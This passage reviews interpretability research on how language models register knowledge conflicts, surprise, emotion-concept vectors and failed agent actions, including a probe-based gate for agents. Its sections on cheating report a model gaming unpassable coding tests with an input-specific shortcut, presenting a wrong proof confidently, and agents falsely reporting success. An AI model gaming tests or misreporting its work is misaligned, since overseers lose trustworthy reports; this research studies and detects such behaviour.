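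Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed attention heads one at a time from a small Gemma model. They tested it on questions about capital cities, each preceded by either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph of false evidence. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence, two lowered it when removed after a full paragraph. Removing one head in layer 9 changed the probability by +0.13 after the sentence and −0.17 after the paragraph. A head's role therefore depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream.

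The effects of intervening on individual components also aren't additive. With a persuasive false paragraph in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues' own method therefore uses only attention heads whose effect has the same direction for every type of conflict. It runs the model twice, saving these heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second.

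Some attention heads that seem to overrule a model's memory may not respond to conflict at all, and may partly be repeating recent words. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes "entrainment heads" that process information from the prompt even when it is irrelevant to the question, as when a prompt mentions Germany and Moscow and then asks for the capital of Nigeria.

The wording of the question and unrelated text in the prompt also affect whether a model repeats a false statement from the prompt or gives its memorised answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question, with the same false statement in the prompt, could change how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. For Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%, while in other model families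 unrelated text often lowered it. A probe that predicts which answer a model will give may therefore need new training data for each style of prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues multiplied the hidden state after each layer by the model's final output matrix, as if that layer were the last. Across model families, the scores for the memorised and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the 2024 results, in which the conflict signal peaked just before the middle.

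### From the signal to the reply

Newer and larger models still have trouble with these conflicts. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When the task was instead to answer only from the passage, an implausible contradiction lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. A warning from a probe would thus be most valuable for plausible contradictions, where an unusual word is also least likely to help the probe.

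*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) looked at whether models tell the user about a conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. In those cases, anyone who could see the reasoning would find the conflict without a probe. The most common pattern, though, was "silent adoption", in which a model followed the document and mentioned no conflict anywhere. Models were misled most often, and mentioned the conflict least often, on a set of psychology questions. It is an open question whether their hidden states registered the conflict.

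Conflicts can also come up partway through an answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) proposes a probe that checks every token while a model reasons about an image and some text. It labels each token as free of conflict or as involving a conflict between two of three sources: the image, the text and the model's stored knowledge. Very few tokens involve a conflict, so training gives them extra weight.

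### Contradictions within a text

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 examples of documents that disagree with each other. Some documents contain misinformation or a faulty inference, and others differ because they date from different times, take different political views or describe different people with the same name. About 70% of the examples come unaltered from existing datasets. (An agent whose notes disagree with what it observes faces a similar conflict, which a later section covers.)

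For each type of conflict, Yang and colleagues trained probes to separate the conflicting documents from a consistent version. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 for most types in the middle or late layers. They detected differences in dates and shared names at earlier layers than misinformation and faulty inferences. This order makes sense if later layers do the more demanding comparisons. However, the probes may have detected the date conflicts early by relying on little more than the explicit timestamps that the researchers had added to much of that data.

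The models still resolved the conflicts poorly. On faulty inferences, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right conclusion 24.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the seven models tested, did so 44.3% of the time. The models also relied too much on whichever document came first. When documents (about three on average) described different people with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of the documents' total influence on Llama's summary.

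This bias was visible in the hidden states. Yang and colleagues recorded Llama's state for each document alone and took the average as a neutral point. At every layer, the state for all the documents together was shifted from that point towards the state for the first document. Steering it back raised accuracy on conflicts about dates from 19.5% to 38.7%. However, the steering direction corrects for position and contains no information about whether the documents conflict. For these models, detecting a conflict and weighing its two sides seem to be separate problems.

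A single sentence can also contradict itself by describing something impossible, such as a figure that is both a square and a circle. A false sentence can still describe something possible, since Sydney could have been the capital of Australia. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 short statements based on 17 philosophical puzzles to Gemma 3 4B. Each puzzle had four versions of a contradiction, paradox or unresolved question, and one coherent statement on the same topic, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle."

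The model called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones. When Lee reduced its answers to coherent or not coherent, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.67. A probe reached 0.79 at layer 18 on puzzles left out of its training, while classifiers based on length or wording stayed at or below 0.54. The signal was absent from the initial token vectors and grew over the middle layers, as in the studies of knowledge conflicts.

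The model strongly favoured one label, so a misplaced threshold like the one in the previous section could explain the gap between 0.67 and 0.79. The gap does not necessarily mean that the model conceals what it has computed. The study is also small and exploratory. Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control and every other statement as a variation on a puzzle, so the probe might have learned that difference. The poor results of the wording classifiers make this less likely. Lee did not intervene on the hidden states and does not claim that the model has a single concept of impossibility.

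The most demanding tests so far concern grammar. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect broken grammatical rules. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word and cover 13 phenomena such as subject–verb agreement. The six models tested gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 74% to 80% of pairs, so they were sensitive to the rules.

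Hardy and Padó used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on their grammatical counterparts, then deleted them. If these features detect violations, deleting them should make the ungrammatical sentence more probable than deleting random features does, leave the grammatical sentence almost unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical sentence more than the grammatical one. The first prediction held for most grammatical phenomena, but all three held with statistical significance for only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2. No features were shared by all the phenomena.

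Features that appear to detect errors often track something else, as in the case of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2. Deleting the candidate features raised the average log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. These similar increases suggest that the features reflect general fluency, and that they differ between right and wrong sentences only because wrong ones tend to be less fluent.

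A violation signal could still exist, either spread over several layers or merged with other features by the autoencoders. A linear probe might find it, since a probe can combine many features that mean little individually. But none of the probes for conflict or incoherence in this section has passed a test as strict as these three. A comparable test for a knowledge-conflict probe would delete its direction and check that this changes how the model handles contradictory passages but not consistent ones.

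## Do models represent surprise at what they read?

Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in a passage can make it surprising as well as false. The model's output probabilities show how unexpected each token was. It takes a separate experiment to find out whether the hidden states also contain this quantity, and whether it affects what the model does next.

### Surprise calculated from the output

Input surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it then read:

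S = −log P(token)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token that the model considered certain has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. A high value can mean that the token was odd, or only that the text could have continued in many ways. The entropy of the model's prediction helps to separate these cases:

H = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's own prediction, so the difference S − H, the excess surprise, measures how far a token's surprise exceeds that average. If the model assigned a token probability 0.01 and the entropy was 1 nat, the excess surprise is 4.6 − 1 = 3.6 nats. If the model had instead assigned 100 tokens a probability of 0.01 each, the surprise of each token and the entropy would both be 4.6 nats, and the excess surprise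 would be zero.

Psycholinguists use the same quantity to study human readers. According to surprisal theory, which *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) traces to Hale (2001) and Levy (2008), the effort of processing a word is proportional to S. The theory uses only the probabilities and doesn't specify how a reader or a model represents them. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that different language models' predictions correlate well with human behaviour on the same task, even though the models' hidden states are very different. So two models can give a word the same surprise but encode it in different ways.

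Surprise also differs from contradiction, since a rare but correct surname has a high S and a falsehood that the model has often read has a low one. For an agent, an important contradiction may produce little surprise. If a deleted file still appears in a directory listing, as in the first section's example, its name has probably occurred several times already, and models readily predict repeated text. The listing would then contradict the expected result of the deletion without containing any improbable tokens.

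### Surprise in the hidden states

A group of researchers looked for an internal counterpart of S in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They calculated each token's surprise from the model's prediction at the previous position, grouped the hidden states from lowest to highest surprise, and averaged each group. At layer 21, the averages lay in order along a smooth curve. The researchers found the same pattern for seven related quantities, including excess surprise and the entropy of the model's next prediction.

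An ordered curve of averages is fairly weak evidence by itself, because sorting tokens by surprise also sorts them by other properties. Surprising tokens are more often rare words or the first part of a word.

The hidden state at layer 21 also can't contain the exact value of S that an outside observer calculates, because the model doesn't finish its prediction until layer 80. The arithmetic check similarly ran before the sum was ready. Layer 21 can therefore encode only an estimate of S, perhaps based on an unfinished prediction.

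The better evidence comes from changing the surprise. The researchers first did this with real tokens. They kept a context fixed, appended tokens from 20 different ranks of the model's prediction, from its first choice down to unlikely ones, and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. The relative change was roughly linear:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

In the example above, the entropy was 1 nat and the excess surprise was 3.6 nats. If a were 0.1 and β were 0, the entropy of the next prediction would rise by 36%, to 1.36 nats, so the model would be less certain about what follows the unexpected token.

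The slope a was similar for the chat model starting a reply and for both the chat and base models reading web pages. The intercept β was close to zero on web pages but strongly negative in chat, so in chat entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers connect this with chat formatting, but they measured chat only at the start of a reply, where the first word may determine more of what follows than a word in the middle of a web page does.

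They then steered the hidden states without changing the text, moving them in layers 0 to 39 towards the average for a chosen level of surprise. Output entropy rose when they steered towards high surprise and fell when they steered towards low surprise, by roughly as much as the chosen level would suggest. Because the words stayed the same, the direction is much harder to dismiss as a by-product of rare words.

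Steering towards the averages for the entropy of the next prediction had almost no effect. The target values covered a range of 0.93 nats, but the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. Experimenters can therefore find the model's upcoming uncertainty in its hidden states, but changing that representation hardly changes the uncertainty. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the entropy test used different layers (4 to 20) and three times the relative strength, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

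Nobody has yet shown how the surprise signal reaches the output. One candidate is the "entropy neurons" that *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined in GPT-2 and other models. These neurons write large values into the residual stream in directions that favour no particular token. The model rescales the whole vector before it computes token scores, so a large value in such a direction shrinks the vector's other components. This brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. If surprising input activated these neurons, that would produce the observed effect, but the steering experiments did not test for this.

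### Replies that start on an unplanned topic

The same researchers also studied surprise about something larger than a token. They gave the chat model eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The replies were concentrated on a few topics, much more than the base model's were. The topic seems to be largely determined before the chat model writes the first word.

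To violate such a plan, they used a prefill, which is text placed at the start of a reply as if the model had written it. They asked the model to describe haggis, then put the first few words of its answer ("Haggis is") at the start of its reply to the open request about food. The model had produced these words itself, but they matched only the request to describe haggis. In all eight subject areas, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply, up to token 300, was higher when it had not been asked for the prefilled topic.

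This might have a duller explanation. An open request allows more kinds of answer than a specific one, which could raise entropy whatever the model had planned. The base model is a useful check because it saw the same requests and prefills, and its entropy was higher after the specific request. The openness of the request therefore doesn't raise entropy in every model, although training could have changed how the chat model responds to it. The experiment also didn't establish that the rise runs through the surprise directions found earlier. (Llama can sometimes say that a reply was prefilled, which a later section covers.)

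### Different codes for a model's own text

All these measurements depend on who wrote the text. Across several families of chat models, output entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own replies than on text from elsewhere. Chat models can also recognise their own writing when asked. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own outputs from human text, while the base version could not.

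In the 70B model, the researchers compared the directions that encode surprise and entropy in three settings. They measured cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and negative for opposed ones.

| Compared with the base model reading web text | Cosine similarity at layer 21 |
|---|---|
| Chat model reading web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities |
| Chat model writing its own replies | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight |

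The chat model therefore encodes surprise about web text much as the base model does. For its own replies, it uses directions nearly perpendicular or slightly opposed to those for web text. For most of the quantities, including input surprise, the averages still form a similar curve, but the curve is rotated. The chat model's two settings differed from each other in the same way.

No one seems to have tested what this implies for agents that read tool output, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. The model did not write the tool output, so it may represent surprise there as it does in web text. A probe fitted to the model's own replies would then miss most of that surprise. The probe's reading might also jump whenever the text switches from the model's words to a tool's, even if the tool's output was predictable. It would be safer to fit the probe on tool output and test it on both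 predictable and unexpected results.

However, the experiment varied both author and format. The model's own replies were in chat format and the web text was not, so the rotation may depend on the format instead of the author. Tool output is text the model didn't write but reads inside a chat, so it is unclear which of the two codes applies. The researchers say they do not know what happens when a model's own text alternates with tool results and files.

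### A missing attachment

A second line of work starts from the concept of surprise instead of from probabilities. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. The researchers then averaged the model's hidden states over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion is the mean over its stories minus the mean over all emotions, a common way to build a steering direction.

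They also removed from each vector the main directions in which hidden states vary on neutral text. To measure how active a vector is at a token, they projected the token's hidden state onto the vector, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these vectors represent concepts of emotions and do not imply that the model experiences anything. The vectors respond to the emotion relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. The "surprised" vector could therefore activate while an agent reads a novel, even if nothing is wrong in the agent's own task.

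In one test conversation, a user said they had attached a contract and asked the model to find the payment term, but there was no attachment. The "surprised" vector was barely active on the user's message. Its activation rose sharply in the model's written reasoning, most of all on phrases such as "I don't see" and "There's no file". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond broadly when an assumption turns out to be false.

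By then the model had written about the mismatch in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have caught it without the vector. The example also came from a search of the highest-activating transcripts among more than 6,000. Such a search can show that the vector sometimes responds to a mismatch, but not how often it fails to or how often it responds to something else.

The wording may account for part of the rise. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Google's base model Gemma 2 27B and found a very similar arrangement of the vectors. But passages that strongly activated "surprised" and "desperate" also showed activity on negative contractions such as "don't". At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. If Claude's vector behaves similarly, "I don't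 see" would raise its activation partly because of the grammar. A simple control would be a reply such as "I don't see any problem with this clause", which also contains "I don't see" but involves no mismatch.

Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence that their vectors respond to meaning. When they changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, the activity of vectors such as "afraid" changed too. They did not report a matched test of the "surprised" vector for missing documents.

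Other vectors responded to mismatches during the model's training. The "panicked" vector was active when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20, and when it could not find a user whose permissions it had to change. The "frustrated" vector was active when a graphical interface did not respond as expected. These examples were also chosen for high activation. They suggest that a detector built only on the "surprised" vector would miss some mismatches, because the model's hidden states may represent them with a different concept.

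### Repeated failure and cheating

The evidence for the "desperate" vector is stronger, because Sofroniew and colleagues both tracked it and steered with it. They used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers, with a time limit of 0.0001 seconds for 100,000 numbers. Python's built-in function took about five times as long.

The vector's activity was low during the first attempt, rose when a test failed, and kept rising with further failures. It was also high when the model considered exploiting the tests. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sums almost at once. The model wrote a function that checked whether a list looked evenly spaced and then applied the formula. When the tests passed, the vector's activity fell, rose somewhat while the model checked the result, and fell again.

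The vector became less active because the visible failures had stopped. This drop is a problem for an error detector because the model had not solved the task. Its function could still give wrong sums for other lists.

Across seven such tasks, steering changed how often the model cheated. Strength is a fraction of the typical length of the hidden state, and a negative value subtracts the vector:

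| Vector | Cheating at strength −0.1 | Cheating at strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

On the list task, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering. Adding "desperate" at half the maximum strength raised the rate to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this, because adding "calm" at the same strength had the opposite effect.

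The model's text did not always show the effect of steering. When steered away from "calm", the model wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat, but when steered towards "desperate", it cheated in a composed, methodical tone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, suggests that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation could reduce such cheating.

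Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the desperation vector may track a situation instead of an emotion. People use the language of desperation to describe having no way forward, so a vector extracted from stories about desperate characters would also pick up a representation of being stuck. On this view, the vector's activation falls when the model finds a way forward, even a dishonest one.

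A case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview fits this account well. The model had to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, then less active when the model settled for a trivial special case. By the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors were rising while the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. Whatever these vectors represent, they did not track whether the proof was correct.

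Peiris goes further and suggests that desperation does not cause the cheating, partly because steering towards it left no visible desperation in the text. This is less convincing, because adding the vector did change how often the model cheated, and a direction can affect a decision without affecting the tone. The steering result still leaves open what the direction means. Peiris proposes checking whether features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they did, that would suggest that desperation accompanies the decision to cheat rather than causing it.

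In another case from Anthropic's system card, the model needed a command-line tool, but the tool returned no output. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed silently, while the "desperate" vector rose gradually over 847 attempts. The model also wrote code comments that called its workarounds desperate, so there was a warning sign in the text too. But the early peak in "frustrated" suggests that hidden states can respond even when a tool returns nothing and there are no surprising words to read.

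## Do agents register that an action has failed?

In an example from *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a phone agent has to turn on Wi-Fi. Its notes say that it tapped the toggle and completed the task, but the toggle is off on the current screen. The model that chooses the agent's next action assigned a probability of 0.65 to stopping, which would have ended the task with the Wi-Fi still off. A linear probe on the same model's hidden state, trained on other goals, put the probability that the step had worked at 0.00.

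A record-state mismatch occurs when an agent's notes record a step as successful but the current observation shows that it failed. This can happen when an action fails without an error message, such as a tap that misses the button, and the agent bases its notes on what it meant to do. The agent may then falsely report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that, among agents that explicitly announce completion, such reports made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps.

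*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) points out that an agent that reports success after making no progress may have misjudged the situation, or may be using the report as a default way to exit. The agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which explanation is correct, but its hidden states could help to distinguish them.

### Five versions of one decision

Many agents use a language model that writes out some reasoning before each action. A decision model instead reads the goal, the agent's record of earlier steps, the current observation and a question with fixed options, then gives every option a probability in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. This is faster and cheaper, but Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a phone agent's task completion rate fell by 13 to 18 points after a decision model called Jev began choosing its actions, partly because the agent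 stopped too early.

The study tested Jev, which is available only as a hosted service, and seven open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The test cases came from three domains: text descriptions of real Android screens from 245 apps; ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each domain, the study examined a decision that makes sense only if the previous step worked: declaring the task complete, moving on to the next subgoal, or buying the product.

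For each of 1,235 such decisions, they wrote five versions of the input that differed only in the record and the observation:

| Version | Record contains the action | Record claims success | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | The step worked |
| Done + claim | Yes | Yes | The step worked |
| Honest | No | No | Nothing has changed |
| Logged | Yes | No | Nothing has changed |
| Logged + claim | Yes | Yes | Nothing has changed |

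In the Honest version, the agent hasn't tried the action yet. If L is the log-probability of the committing option, three differences measure what moves the decision:

observation effect = L(Done) − L(Logged)

log effect = L(Logged) − L(Honest)

claim effect = L(Logged + claim) − L(Logged)

An effect of +0.7 roughly doubles the probability. The results for two open models, each with 4 billion parameters, were:

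| Domain and model | Commits after a failure recorded as a success | Observation effect | Log effect | Claim effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, decider-4b | 95% | +0.05 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Phones, Kev-4B | 96% | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| ALFWorld, decider-4b | 90% | +1.19 | +2.60 | +1.28 |
| ALFWorld, Kev-4B | 80% | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.32 |
| WebShop, decider-4b | 100% | +0.02 | +3.71 | +0.07 |
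| WebShop, Kev-4B | 53% | +0.11 | +0.31 | +0.23 |

Four models, including Jev, were tested in all three domains. They committed after 53% to 100% of the failures that were marked as successes in the record, and the record had the largest average effect in every combination of model and domain. When the record showed success, changing the observation from failure to success raised the log-probability by at most 0.24, which multiplies the probability by about 1.3.

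Some reliance on the record is reasonable, because an agent that never tapped the toggle has probably not switched it on, and a long screen description may leave the outcome unclear. But after a failed action in ALFWorld, the observation is "Nothing happens.", and the models still moved on in 80% to 97% of cases with a false claim.

Training the models to make decisions doesn't seem to have created this tendency. Both models in the table are built on Qwen3.5-4B, whose base version already had a claim effect of +0.51 on phones and an observation effect of only +0.02. Larger models may do somewhat better. Kev-9B gave the phone screen slightly more weight than either part of the record, but it still declared the task complete after 65% of the claimed failures.

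The false claims in these tests were fixed sentences, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested summaries written by a language model. Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to be critical, summarised 200 failed phone steps from descriptions of the screen before and after each step. 78 of the summaries (39%) stated or implied that the step had worked. After reading these, three decision models declared the task complete 77%, 94% and 80% of the time, compared with 26%, 48% and 27% after honest summaries. Qwen3.5-9B also judged which summaries claimed success, and nobody checked its judgments by hand.

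Text in the record can also affect an agent's next action apart from what it says about the outcome. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six very small models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. The change can be split in two:

change in log P(repeat) = effect of the call's text + effect of the failure message

Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. To isolate the effect of the call's text, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, and found that the text accounted for 83% of the increase. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the effects may differ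 in size in larger models. But the log effect in *Claim Laundering* may have a similar cause, since an action's name appears in the log whether or not the action worked.

### What the probe can read

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on the hidden state from which each open model reads off its answer. The label was whether the step had taken effect. They tested every probe on apps, tasks or shopping goals left out of its training, and compared it with the model's own score for the committing option. They also trained a classifier on the text alone. These are the AUROCs for the three open models tested in every domain:

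| | Phones | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score, all versions | 0.63–0.69 | 0.72–0.92 | 0.55–0.72 |
| Probe, all versions | 0.77–0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's own score, versions with a claim | 0.51–0.61 | 0.72–0.96 | 0.53–0.65 |
| Probe, versions with a claim | 0.74–0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Text classifier | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect probe scores in ALFWorld and WebShop are weak evidence of what the models compute, because failed steps there leave fixed traces in the text and a word-based classifier also scores perfectly. They do show that the models had evidence of failure in their input and often failed to use it. The phone tasks are a better test because a probe has to infer failure from a long list of screen elements. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.80 there, compared with 0.59 for the text classifier.

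Even on phones, the figures for all five versions slightly overstate the probe's performance. The action is missing from the record only in the Honest version, which always counts as a failure. A probe that checked only whether the record included the action would rank Honest below both successful versions and tie on the remaining two-thirds of the pairs, for an AUROC of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67. That shortcut can't work among the versions with a claim, because their records are identical and only the screen differs. The probes still reached 0.74 to 0.79 on them.

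The text classifier was also a fairly weak baseline, because it only counted words and word pairs on the screen and could not relate them to the goal. For example, a Wi-Fi toggle that is off can mean success or failure, depending on whether the goal was to turn Wi-Fi off or on. The probe's advantage therefore suggests that the model has compared the screen with the goal.

That is still less than registering a failed action. The label is the same whether an action failed or the agent never tried it, so a probe can predict the label accurately by detecting only that the goal is not yet met. Someone has to compare the probe's output with the record or with the model's decision to find the mismatch, much as finding the mistake in the first section's smoking example required comparing the probe's output with the model's answer.

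The model's own scores suggest that it has different problems in different domains. In ALFWorld, when the record listed an action as successful, decider-4b's scores ranked actual successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.96, yet the model moved on after 90% of the failures. This looks like the misplaced threshold described earlier. On phones, the AUROC was 0.51, so no threshold could separate successes from failures.

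### When the record reaches the decision

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to find where in decider-4b, a 32-layer model, the record starts to affect the answer. One layer at a time, they copied the activations at the answer position from one version of a case into its paired version, and measured how much of the difference in log-probability between the two this reproduced.

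Patching before layer 16 had no effect. At layer 24, it reproduced 60% of the observation's effect on phones and 72% in ALFWorld, but only 25% and 21% of the claim's effect, and 12% of the effect of a logged click in WebShop. By layer 30, it reproduced 62%, 46% and 61% of these three record effects. The answer position thus receives most of the observation's contribution before most of the record's. A probe near layer 20 can read the state before the record's influence has fully arrived.

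The same order appeared in the 48-layer decider-12b, though on phones the two were closer together. At layer 32, patching reproduced 66% of the observation's effect, 42% of the log's and 38% of the claim's.

These percentages are shares of each input's own effect, so they describe the effect's timing and not its strength. They also come only from pairs whose log-probabilities differed by more than 0.2. On phones, the observation changed decider-4b's log-probability by 0.05 on average, so the phone result probably describes decisions in which the screen mattered more than usual. Patching also doesn't establish that the last layers erase the observation's contribution, because the record may add a larger one.

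When the researchers removed the record's tokens from layer 20 onwards, the model still moved on after 59% of failed ALFWorld steps, the same rate as before. Removing them from layer 12 onwards lowered this to 26%. A likely explanation is that later tokens, including the question and the options, have already picked up the record's content by layer 20. Steering the answer position was only partly successful. On a set of synthetic cases in which the record falsely claimed completion, it raised the model's accuracy from 48% to 70% at best, while reading the probe directly reached 89%.

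### A gate on committing decisions

The researchers therefore left the model alone and built a gate, called EviGate, that can override its decision:

1. The decision model makes its normal pass, and the gate takes the hidden state at the answer position in one middle layer.
2. A linear probe turns that state into a probability that the last step worked.
3. If the model has chosen to commit and this probability is below a threshold, the gate blocks the choice.
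4. The agent takes the most probable option that does not commit it. In ALFWorld, it retries the failed action.

The threshold is the one that gave the best balanced accuracy on separate calibration cases. The gate computes only one weighted sum, which adds at most 2% to the time per decision. Separately asking the model whether the last step worked nearly doubles that time.

On the paired phone cases, the gate was useful but far from reliable. With decider-4b, it let 25% of failed steps through and blocked 27% of successful ones. Deleting the record from the input was much worse. It stopped nearly all false completions but also blocked 93% of correct ones, because the input no longer showed what the model had already done. *StateWise* (2026) reports the same trade-off for agents with a stored memory. One wrong entry led to failed tasks and unsafe actions, and removing it reduced the harm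 but also removed information the agent needed.

Blocking a bad decision helps only if the agent then does something better, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also ran complete agents with decider-4b choosing the actions. They made 30% of the relevant actions in ALFWorld and WebShop fail silently. For phones, they had no Android emulator and used a text simulator, where the decisive tap failed 40% of the time at the first attempt and the record called 70% of the failures successes. Task success was:

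| | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Second question | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Gate fitted on the offline pairs | not run | 58.2% | 2.5% |
| Gate fitted on states from the target setting | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Random blocking at a similar rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |

In ALFWorld the gate added 18.7 points, but random blocking achieved most of that gain, and the gate's 3.0-point advantage over it could be chance (95% interval −1.5 to 7.5). About 80% of the steps that reached the gate there had really failed, so retrying was usually a good idea. The evidence for the gate is stronger in WebShop, where it beat random blocking by 9.0 points (4.5 to 13.5), and in the simulator, where it did so by 4.7 (1.7 to 8.2).

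In WebShop, the agent bought 78 products without the gate and 46 with it. The success rates on the 200 shopping goals correspond to 17 and 27 correct purchases, so the share of purchases that were correct rose from about 22% to 59%. Overall success remained low partly because the agent often navigated away after a blocked purchase and never selected the missing option. The probe also helped choose among 16 complete attempts at the same goal. It picked a successful attempt for 40% of the goals, compared with 28% for the model's own judgment. A perfect selector would have reached 44%.

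The second question did as well as the gate in the simulator and ALFWorld, where the text shows the failure plainly. In WebShop, it did slightly worse than no check. A developer whose tools report failures clearly may therefore not need access to hidden states.

A gate fitted on the offline pairs blocked 95% of purchases in WebShop, which left the agent with a success rate of 2.5%. Real runs differ from the constructed cases; for example, the agent writes a thought before every action. Refitting the probe on 148 states from the ALFWorld agent, or 480 from the WebShop agent, fixed the problem. These are small numbers, but anyone who changes the agent may have to collect labels again.

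### Training the decision itself

If the hidden state contains the evidence, training could teach the model to use it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned decider-4b on the five versions, raising the probability of committing when the step had worked and lowering it otherwise. The table gives how often the model still committed after a failure recorded as a success:

| Training data | Phones | ALFWorld | WebShop |
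|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| 2,755 phone cases | 47% | 91% | 100% |
| 1,000 cases from each domain | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,755 phone cases and 1,000 from each other domain | 47% | 0.3% | 0% |

Training on phones made the model's phone decisions depend more on the observation, whose effect rose from +0.02 to +1.34, and less on the claim, whose effect fell from +0.74 to +0.08. Among records containing a claim of success, the trained model's own score separated real successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the original model's probe. Accuracy on two unrelated tasks did not fall.

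But the change did not transfer to the other domains at all. The model seems to have learned what an unfinished task looks like on a phone screen, rather than a general rule that observations override records. Fine-tuning and the gate both depend on labelled cases from the setting where they are used, and fine-tuning needed thousands while the gate needed hundreds. The researchers have not tested the fine-tuned model in a running agent.

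### When the observation is wrong

In all of these experiments, the researchers made the observation correct and any conflicting record wrong. Tools can also return wrong information. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions using a search tool that returned the right pages, nothing useful, or paragraphs from other pages. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of 44.8 with the right pages, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with the wrong paragraphs. GPT-4o, a stronger model, fell from 52.7 with no evidence to 2.8 with the wrong paragraphs. An agent trained always to follow the latest observation would be more likely to be misled by wrong tool results.

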